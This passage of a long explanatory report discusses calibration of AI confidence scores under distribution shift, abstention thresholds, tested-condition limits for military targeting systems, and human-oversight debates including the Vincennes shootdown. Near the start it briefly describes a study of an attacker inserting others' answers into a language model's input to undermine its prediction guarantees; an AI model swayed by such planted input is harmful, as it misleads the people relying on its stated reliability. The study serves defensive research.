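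Mistakes in the labels matter less if they are random. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that random mistakes usually make the prediction sets larger than necessary, so they contain the right answer at least as often as intended. Deliberately misleading inputs are harder to deal with. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers an attacker who puts other participants' answers into a language model's input to influence it. Reweighting the old cases to match new conditions cannot restore the coverage, because the attacker can change those answers at any time, so there are no fixed conditions to match.

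### Ensembles and changes to training

An ensemble is a group of networks, each trained from a different random starting point, whose probabilities the developer averages. Suppose three networks give a vehicle a 98% probability of being a launcher, and two give it a 98% probability of being a truck. The average probability of a launcher is 60%, which reflects the uncertainty much better than any single network's score. This relies on the networks making different mistakes. If all five have learned to associate concrete pads with launchers, they will all give a truck on a pad a 98% probability of being a launcher, and the average will also be 98%.

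Developers can also change how they train the network. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some training images, because networks often use texture as a shortcut. They also adjust any training step that would worsen calibration on ordinary images. On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, their method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.2 to 2.4 points. It needs no data from the new setting, but it assumes the shift mainly affects fine detail.

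Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that two image classifiers and a language model were best calibrated early in training. Further training made them only slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Their remedy keeps the final model's probabilities close to those of the early version.

*CALIBER* trains language models with an added reward for stating accurate probabilities. The model states one probability before reasoning about a question and another after answering. Training compares the first with how often the model solves that question, and the second with whether that answer was right. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the method's calibration error on mathematics questions was 52.5% lower than that of the best alternative that used a single probability. The training needs questions whose answers software can check. The retraining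 in *NOVA* also relied on known right answers.

### How well the corrections survive a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared calibration methods under distribution shift in an early large-scale study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training set. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises the other main results: corrections applied after training were inadequate, and ensembles performed better. Later studies often start from these findings, but the networks tested date from 2019 or earlier.

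Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether the pattern still held. They compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three established ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on 97 shifted versions of it. Of these, 95 applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, at five levels of severity. Another contained 10,000 newly gathered photographs, and the last contained 7,500 chosen because they had fooled a ResNet.

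On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling corrected this, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1.

As the corruption became more severe, the older models' calibration worsened, as it had in 2019, but the newer models' calibration improved. On the newly gathered photographs, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

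Hekler and colleagues explain this partly as two errors offsetting each other. A shift generally raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which brings the two closer together if the model starts out underconfident. But the newer models also moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

Correcting the underconfidence removes this margin of safety. Suppose a model's confidence score is 80% on clear photographs, but it is right 90% of the time. Temperature scaling raises the score to 90%. If fog then lowers accuracy to 80%, the original score would be right and the corrected one would be 10 points too high. The results for EVA fit this explanation. Temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth, and more elaborate corrections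 also increased it. After correction, the newer models still had lower calibration errors than the older ones, including under severe shifts.

Hekler and colleagues then retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin photographs, calibration worsened as accuracy fell for every design, including the newer ones. They therefore attribute the good ImageNet results more to training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, than to the designs. A hospital with a few thousand scans can't count on the same benefit. They still recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, because that combination had the lowest calibration error on the corrupted skin photographs.

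Temperature scaling does not always fail under a shift, as Zhang and colleagues' results for networks with standard training show.

| New data | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, 10 categories | 23.5 points | 17.2 points |
| Corrupted photographs, 100 categories | 41.2 points | 13.3 points |
| Corrupted photographs, 200 categories | 25.8 points | 36.2 points |
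| Tissue slides from another hospital | 12.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 15.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Satellite images of other regions | 41.9 points | 5.7 points |

The correction helped in five of the six cases, including all three in which the shift arose naturally. A correction that lowers a model's confidence on familiar data can also help on new data if the model is overconfident there too. But the developer can't tell from the familiar data whether the correction will be large enough or will make calibration worse.

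Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that temperature scaling gave almost no benefit when cloud covered satellite images. They tested 16 pretrained networks, training only a final layer for each task and fitting the temperature on 400 clear images. At the middle of five levels of simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the calibration error from 40.0 to 40.3 points for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 24.1 to 25.1 points for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining on satellite or aerial images therefore did not protect the first group from miscalibration, although the two groups also differed in design and size.

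Ensembles of five final layers helped somewhat at that level of cloud but left large errors, and for one network they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 points to 10.8. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain whole networks, and doing so might give different results.

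*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) examines images that are clear rather than clouded but show unfamiliar types within familiar categories, such as a ship shown to a network that has learned "vehicle" from cars and aircraft. Across five networks and five sets of images, accuracy on the unfamiliar types was 30–70%, while average confidence was 64–90%. In one network, unfamiliar types reduced confidence by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 17.3 points for image corruption that lowered accuracy by the same amount. Recalibration fitted on familiar types narrowed the gap in calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar types but did not close it.

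The problem was smaller when the training data covered a category more densely. With thousands of species in the training data, accuracy on new species from the same biological orders fell by 7–13 points, compared with 29–40 points on the other sets of images.

Labelled examples from the new setting can help much more. *Baszta* (2026) describes software that detects harmful text in Polish and reports its F1 scores on text from a new source. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Corrections fitted on the old text raised an early version's score only from 0.18 to about 0.22. The developers fitted a later version's temperatures and decision thresholds on part of the new text, and it scored 0.70 on the rest.

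Without new labels, developers can assume a mathematical form for the shift and estimate its size from the new inputs. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, used such an estimate to weight the old cases and tested whether also using it to adjust the model's predictions helped. In a simulation where the assumed form was right and the inputs were informative, the adjustment made the prediction sets about 30% smaller and kept coverage close to the target. In other simulations it greatly reduced coverage, and it had no consistent benefit on real data.

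The corrections therefore work best when developers know what has changed, have labelled examples of it, or trained the model on something similar.

### When the labels contain the same error

None of these methods can remove an error that affects both the inputs and the labels. For the sensor with 10 metres of noise and a 30-metre offset, a developer could take many single readings of objects at known positions and use conformal prediction to find the distance within which 95% of the errors fall.

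If surveyors measured the positions independently, the errors are centred on 30 metres and the method gives an interval of 46 metres either way, which is wide but contains the object 95% of the time. The developer can also see the offset and subtract it. If the positions came from long averages of the same sensor's readings, they are 30 metres out as well. The errors then seem to be centred on zero, and the method gives an interval of about 20 metres either way, which contains the object only 15% of the time.

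A more sophisticated method would have the same problem, because these labels, like the readings alone, cannot separate the object's position from the offset.

The old building register has the same effect on a confidence score. The system reported 90% confidence and matched the register 90% of the time, although only 60% of the sites were military. Temperature scaling on those labels would therefore leave the score at 90%. Importance weighting would count some of the wrong labels more heavily than others, and networks trained on the register would all learn its mistakes. Adaptive conformal prediction would produce sets that contained the register's answer at the promised rate, but they might contain the correct answer less often.

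### Stating a range for the bias

Defenders of correction can reply that a calculation can explicitly include a bias that has not been measured. In a sensitivity analysis, the developer states a range for how large the bias might be, repeats the calculation for values across that range, and reports all the results. Bradley and colleagues did this for the vaccine surveys when they recalculated the errors assuming that the official count was off by up to 5%. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise adapts its prediction sets using explicit assumptions about how the labels were corrupted.

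For the register, the developer might assume that up to 40% of the entries listed as military are out of date, and that no civilian sites have become military. The system would then report a confidence of 54–90% instead of 90%, a range that includes the true figure of 60%. If the developer had assumed that at most 10% were out of date, the range would have been 81–90%, and the true figure would have been well below it.

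The developer can also start from the confidence a decision requires and calculate how many of the register's military entries can be out of date. If the rules require at least 75% confidence, the limit is one in six. A commander who doubts that the register is that accurate could send people to check a random sample of sites.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, apply a similar idea to prediction sets. They derive a minimum coverage for shifts up to a given size. In experiments on images, their method lost less coverage under a shift than the uncorrected method but produced larger sets.

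The main drawback is a wider interval. After 100 readings, the sensor's 95% interval is about 2 metres either way. Allowing for an offset of up to 40 metres in either direction widens it to 42 metres either way. The consider filter, which treats the offset as a random quantity with a stated spread, has a similar drawback.

The corrected score may be too vague to act on. In the example with two buildings 40 metres apart, a single biased reading gave 98% confidence in the wrong one. If the offset could be up to 30 metres in either direction, the corrected confidence in that building could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to almost 100%. An offset of 10 metres towards the wrong building would make the two equally likely, so the engineer would have to establish that the offset in that direction is less than 10 metres before relying on the system's choice.

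## The view that a score should count only under tested conditions

An engineer who cannot correct a score can still limit where people use it. Oktenli, in *Military AI*, an opinion article, imagines a command-centre screen that shows a recommended attack beside a confidence of 87%. The screen looks the same whether or not testers validated the system in situations like the present one. He argues that the number means something if they did, and almost nothing if the system has never encountered such a case.

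The argument starts from the definition of calibration, since a score is calibrated only for a particular population of cases. Oktenli is mainly concerned with who holds authority. If an operator approves an attack because of a number he cannot interpret, the machine has in effect made the decision, even though it is recorded as a human one. Oktenli does not expect training to solve this, because the number's meaning changes with the situation. He wants every score to come with the range of situations in which testers validated the system, and a statement of whether the present case falls inside it. Outside that range, or when calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act alone would shrink automatically. A buyer could write these requirements into a contract and check that the supplier had met them.

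*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness, using the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A program trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different, and operators can't always see that performance has dropped.

Their report for CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, makes five recommendations, all about people and organisations. Commanders should decide when, where and in what context a unit may use a system, and withdraw it if conditions change too much. Operators should study its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI risks, and record failures.

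Oktenli would build the limit into the machine, whereas CSET relies on commanders to set and enforce it. Probasco and colleagues cite as a precedent the Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions and by a fixed protocol.

### What a specification would contain

Neither proposal describes in detail how the tested range would be written down. For a program that finds missile launchers using aerial images and a register of buildings, part of the description might read as follows (the figures are invented).

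| Camera and angle | Weather | Region | Age of building record | Independently checked answers | Share right at scores of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 30–45° | Clear | Coast | Under 1 year | 600 | 96% |
| A, 30–45° | Rain | Coast | Under 1 year | 300 | 88% |
| A, 45–60° | Clear | Coast | Under 1 year | 300 | 74% |
| A, 30–45° | Clear | Coast | 1–5 years | 250 | 81% |
| B, any angle | Any | Any | Any | 0 | Not tested |

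Each row describes a combination of conditions. The program has results for rain and for steep angles, but none for a steep angle in rain, so that combination counts as untested.

A simple calculation can set an age limit for records. Suppose a new register is 95% accurate, and 4% of its correct entries go out of date each year. It will be 91% accurate after one year, 77% after five and 63% after ten. If the user needs 90% accuracy, entries expire after about 16 months. An entry's age has to be counted from the building's last inspection, because copying an old entry into a new database gives it a new date without making it more accurate.

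An operator in the first row's conditions might see "Launcher. 96% of such answers were right in 600 tests" instead of "90%". With camera B, the screen would show "Launcher. Camera not tested. Refer to an analyst," with no percentage.

In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic instead proposes showing more information with the score. His display would read "92% confident with ±15% calibration error", and would also show when the sensors were last updated, which allies supplied data and when the training data were last checked against current conditions. The ±15% would come from the training distribution, so it could be just as wrong as the 92% in a new setting. The dates would be more useful there if the operator knew when an update or check was too old to rely on.

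### When to hand a case over

Abstention means that the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Whether it should do so depends on the costs. Suppose handing a case over costs 1 unit of staff time and delay, a wrong action costs 50, and a right action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the system is right, then

expected loss from acting = 50 × (1 − p)

The expected loss from acting is below 1, the loss from handing over, only when the probability of being right is above 98%. The system should therefore act above 98% and hand over everything else. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the loss from handing over divided by the loss from a wrong action. If the loss from handing over stays at 1, the threshold is 80% when a wrong action has a loss of 5 and 99.9% when it has a loss of 1,000.

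The rule fails if the score is wrong. At a stated confidence of 99%, the expected loss from acting appears to be 0.5 units, so the system acts. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 10 units, ten times the loss from handing over.

Checking whether conditions match the tests can prevent much of this loss. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence for each of 1,000 cases. In 900 of them, conditions match the tests and the system is right 99% of the time. In the other 100, conditions differ and it is right 80% of the time. Acting on every case produces 29 errors and a loss of 1,450 units. Handing over every case produces a loss of 1,000. If the system acts on the 900 and hands over the 100, the loss is 550. A confidence threshold could not separate the two groups, because every case has the same score.

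A high threshold also requires a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system is right more than 98% of the time, testers need about 150 right answers in a row under the relevant conditions. For 99.9%, they need about 3,000.

The calculation so far assumes that the person reviewing the case makes no mistakes. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from handing over a case is 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5 units, and the threshold falls to 93%. If they consult the same outdated register as the system, they may repeat its errors, and handing over the case achieves very little.

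In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Oktenli describes how a machine might enforce such a rule on autonomous systems, which can act without waiting for approval. A separate mechanism, out of reach of anyone who manipulates the AI's inputs, would decide whether the system should act, hand the case to a person, hold or abort. The system would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived in time. It could still collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval.

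In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Oktenli applies a graded version of this view to a small robot vehicle. Software calculates a trust score from the vehicle's sensors, partly from how much their readings conflict. As the score falls, the vehicle slows from full speed to half speed, then returns home at quarter speed, and finally switches off its motors. The score has to stay high for some time before the vehicle regains authority.

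Oktenli reports that 3.4% of actions were unsafe with his method in his own simulations, compared with 42.3% for a single on–off threshold. He had not yet run the planned hardware test of 75 runs with a $484 rover. The method also works only if something lowers the trust score. Two sensors with the same offset would agree, so the score would not drop and the vehicle would continue at full speed.

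### Answering fewer cases

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more work for people. Suppose tests of 1,000 cases show 2 errors among the 400 answers scored at 99% or higher, 9 among the 300 scored at 95–99%, 20 among the 200 scored at 80–95%, and 40 among the 100 scored below 80%. As before, handing a case to a person costs 1 unit.

| Lowest score on which the system acts | Share of cases answered | Error rate | Total cost if an error costs 50 | Total cost if an error costs 5 |
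|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over everything | 0% | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 40% | 0.5% | 700 | 610 |
| 95% | 70% | 1.6% | 850 | 355 |
| 80% | 90% | 3.4% | 1,650 | 255 |
| Acts on everything | 100% | 7.1% | 3,550 | 355 |

When the penalty for an error is 50 units, the system should answer only 40% of cases. Answering 70% is worse, even though the average error rate is still below 2% and looks acceptable, because the 300 extra answers have an error rate of 3% and their penalties outweigh the benefit of answering. When the penalty is 5 units, the system should answer 90%.

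The table holds only under the tested conditions. If a sensor fault pushed every score above 99%, a system set to the 99% threshold would act on all 1,000 cases, and the cost would rise from 700 units to 3,550 even if the fault caused no new mistakes.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Critics can object that no list of conditions will be complete. Two cameras, four ranges of angle, three kinds of weather, five regions and three ages of record make 360 combinations. At 250 independently checked answers for each combination, testers would need 90,000 answers. Testing specialists at the Department of Defense acknowledge that comprehensive testing of a complicated system is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope, the range in which it works, and so estimate results between the points they tested. They also acknowledge that machine-learning systems lack the theory this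 would require, and that small changes in their inputs can cause erratic changes in their outputs.

Defenders can reply that the list of tested conditions needn't be complete, since a person handles any case not on it. Testers can also start with the combinations that matter most, or cover every pair of conditions by testing about 20 combinations instead of 360. The 20 combinations would miss faults that appear only when three conditions coincide.

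This reply works only for conditions someone can observe. Shaya's radar networks, for example, did badly at a steep angle on vehicle types they had been trained on only at a shallow one. A specification could restrict the angle but not the vehicle type, because the operator is trying to find out the type.

Biased records pose a similar problem because they can look normal. A specification can still set limits on the data's history, such as how recently the records were inspected, how recently the sensor was checked against an independent instrument, and how many separate sources are behind a set of reports. These limits would exclude many old records and some faulty sensors, but not a heated plywood decoy launcher photographed in clear weather at a tested angle, or an entry made last month that was wrong from the start. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs might catch some of these cases,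 but good decoys are designed to look familiar.

### Too many cases and too few people

In the example with serious errors, the system handed over 600 of 1,000 cases. If they all arrived in one day and each took ten minutes, reviewing them would take 100 hours. Military users often adopt these systems to reduce staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that one US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a widely used targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A team of 20 on eight-hour shifts would spend more than half its day on the 600 reviews. Specialist staff may be scarcer still. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which oversees the war in Iran, was cut from ten people to one.

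If delays from a backlog raise the penalty for handing over from 1 unit to 5, the threshold falls from 98% to 90%, so understaffing would seem to justify letting the machine act on weaker evidence. Oktenli's default of inaction avoids this, because a strike that nobody has time to authorise does not happen, but it means missing targets. The default is also less suitable for some tasks. For example, a ship's crew cannot safely let a missile-defence gun abort while a missile approaches.

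### Overrides and official rules

Commanders may override the limit, and the decision rule allows some overrides. If waiting would cause a loss of 25 units and a wrong action a loss of 50, the threshold is 50%, so a commander who acts on a score of 70% is following the rule. An emergency can change the expected losses in this way, but it is no reason to treat an untested score as accurate. A system could log overrides based on changed losses separately from those that rely on an untested score.

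Programme managers can also override limits before a system reaches the field. Ruzic writes that they can acknowledge problems found by adversarial testers and still proceed by declaring the risk acceptable. He wants those testers to have the power to block deployment. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, however, the Pentagon has created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and has called for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

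Some official rules already contain parts of the proposal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see. These data must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also assess whether users can predict what a system will do outside its expected performance envelope, and must support monitoring after deployment, for example through automatic alerts or disengagement. The manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover language models. The department's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that early testing should cover "calibrated trust" between people and machines.

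Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to add purchasing standards for reliability, and to fund more testing before the framework is ready.

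The age of targeting records became an issue after the strike on the school in Minab, which US databases still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes stronger procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike, but mentions no maximum age for a record. Changes to Maven let it reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, but it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it.

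## The dispute over whether human judgement is a sufficient safeguard

When a system declines a case outside its tested conditions, a person has to decide it. Some researchers and most armed forces think trained, accountable people can question outputs to which the software assigns too much confidence. Critics reply that approval becomes a formality when the software has already framed the choice, time is short and the reviewer sees the same biased data.

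### The case for trained people

Armed forces usually describe AI as an aid to human decisions. Japan's defence ministry, for example, wrote in its first AI policy in July 2024 that AI assists human judgement and that people must stay involved.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that education can make human judgement work as a safeguard. They accept that officers might trust AI too much, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly, know their own limits and often lack technical training. But they see over-reliance mainly as human error, which training can reduce. They make an exception for armies whose procedures require staff to follow AI recommendations without thinking, and in that case they blame senior commanders.

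Kahn and colleagues give West Point, the US Army's officer academy, as their example of good training. It teaches every cadet about AI, including those studying English. Cadets also expect to use such tools in combat, so they have a strong reason to learn their limits. In an experiment, cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less often than comparable members of the public, although the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

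This training aims to match officers' trust to a system's real accuracy. An officer should ask how thoroughly the system was tested and how often it was wrong. The system's design also affects trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs push users to verify the output themselves, while some explanations of the output increase misplaced trust.

People may also know things that are missing from the data. An analyst might remember that a barracks became a clinic, or call someone who lives nearby. And a court can punish a person for a reckless decision, which gives that person a reason to check.

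Kahn and colleagues add that people can do as much harm by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice. Training that reduces one error does not necessarily reduce the other. A rule that made officers suspicious of every recommendation could therefore cause some deaths while preventing others.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Kahn and colleagues use the USS Vincennes to illustrate the danger of rejecting correct advice. The US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that Aegis, the ship's radar and missile-control system, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress, but official accounts support only part of that description.

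The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, describes how the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter:

1. Aircraft transmit identification signals, and the military and civilian types differ. The ship received a civilian signal from the airliner and a military one, most likely from an F-14 on the ground. An operator attached the military signal to the airliner.
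2. The officer in charge of air defence accepted this, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both types.
3. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it. The room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the flight was 27 minutes late.
4. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, so he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

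Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, reviewed the inquiry's findings, and his review appears in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, which he called "still a matter for human judgment".

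The Vincennes' crew had no correct identification to reject, but Aegis showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, from which they could have inferred an airliner. They do not seem to have distrusted the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the inquiry's finding that they had misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, though it does show that people can reach a fatal decision from accurate data.

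It also gives critics some support. The captain had less than five minutes to decide. Three other crew members backed the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had not, their agreement added little evidence to the original report.

Crowe doubted that the mistakes changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would probably have treated it the same way. Crowe thought the captain had acted reasonably and recommended displays that show directly whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Cox reports that others in the Navy blamed the captain's aggressiveness.

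The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, did judge the aircraft correctly. It was climbing steadily, gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture because of its more advanced Aegis radar, so he did not pass his conclusion on to its captain.

### When approval becomes a formality

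*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, combines a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. Holland Michel argues that a complex system can merge many steps of analysis that people used to carry out separately. The user then judges only whether to rely on the system. That judgement gets harder as the system takes over more steps, because each adds assumptions that the user cannot see. Even a willing and careful user may be unable to find an error.

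Legal scholars have raised similar concerns. Kahn and colleagues cite Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo among those who warn that badly integrated systems could make operators passive recipients of the software's output. They also cite a report by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, in connection with the argument that this could undermine compliance with the laws of war.

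Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, tells a fictional story of how this might happen. Software flags trucks at a disused community centre and intercepts a text message from a phone there. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the translator is unavailable, so she relies on a machine translation that contains the words "launching soon". Another program gives the phone's owner a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score.

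The analyst has the authority to say no, but the translation, the classified social media posts and the score all come from the same system. The story cannot show how often real reviews happen this way, and some accounts of real reviews are disputed. Early reports about Lavender, Israel's program for generating targets in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made the important decision earlier, when they set the threshold, and the quality of that decision depended on whether the scores were calibrated.

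Even a diligent reviewer can miss errors when relying on the same data as the system. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, 60 because of an outdated register of buildings and 40 for other reasons. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors that their information allows them to see.

| Check | Wrong targets that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One reviewer with independent information about every site | 20 |
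| One reviewer who relies on the same register | 68 |
| Two such reviewers, one after the other | 62 |
| One such reviewer, plus inspections that catch 80% of the outdated entries | 20 |

A second reviewer removes only six more errors, while the inspections remove 48. Reviewers also reject some good recommendations. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 10% of the 900 correct targets would make 90 mistakes of the kind that worries Kahn and colleagues.

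Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They conclude that over-reliance is mainly a matter of training and human factors. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, reports a less hopeful argument by John Zerilli and colleagues. They hold that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people watch a tool more closely if it often fails. People may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

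Pfaff wants to preserve human judgement, but he thinks some outputs are much harder to check than others. An analyst can in principle find out whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, but nobody can verify a prediction of the enemy's intentions before the enemy acts. Even a plan that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation.

### Slowing, restricting or barring use

Critics differ on the remedy. The ICRC does not oppose decision support in itself, and accepts that it could help commanders consider more information. It urges the most caution with software that recommends actions or makes predictions. It says users should have time to deliberate, a second source to check against and a real opportunity to disregard the output. It also notes that a slower tempo, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Slowing down is not always possible,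 as the Vincennes case shows.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would require people to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers to review the systems. They also recommend more training, so their disagreement with Kahn and colleagues is partly about whether training is enough.

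Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and that the remaining errors would fall most heavily on groups that already face discrimination. A ban would prevent those errors, but it would not apply to software that only advises a person.

### What the rules require

Several rules call for human oversight, but they differ in legal force and in what they cover.

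| Rule | Legal force | Covers software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions in attack | Binding international law | Yes, as part of any attack |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN expert group's text | None yet | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military | No |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding EU law once it applies | Yes, for high-risk civilian uses |

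**Precautions in attack.** A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which also binds countries that have not ratified the treaty, such as the United States. It adds that people must make the legal judgements themselves, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. The duty assumes that a commander has some other way to verify the target. What is feasible also depends on the circumstances, so a commander with five minutes has to do less checking than one with five days. Software that speeds up an operation could therefore reduce how much checking seems feasible, unless commanders set aside time for it.

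The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It says that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues recommend something similar. Such training depends on someone knowing those limits and being able to teach them, which is difficult when a bias in the data is still undiscovered.

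A UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons. Its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description excludes software whose recommendations a person approves. A May 2025 draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias.

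The group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep the draft's references to bias. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. In it, the chair says the adopted text requires control and human judgement, and includes measures to reduce risk. He does not mention automation bias. Austria complains that a few delegations got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, and Russia says each state should decide what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey denies that the text creates new legal standards or requires constant direct control.

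The treaty's members then met in Geneva in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from opening treaty negotiations. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

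The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support systems.

Of these rules, Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the overseer in the most detail. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If both compare the same poor photograph, the second check may add little.

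The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 matters more for hospitals than for military targeting. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The facts in dispute

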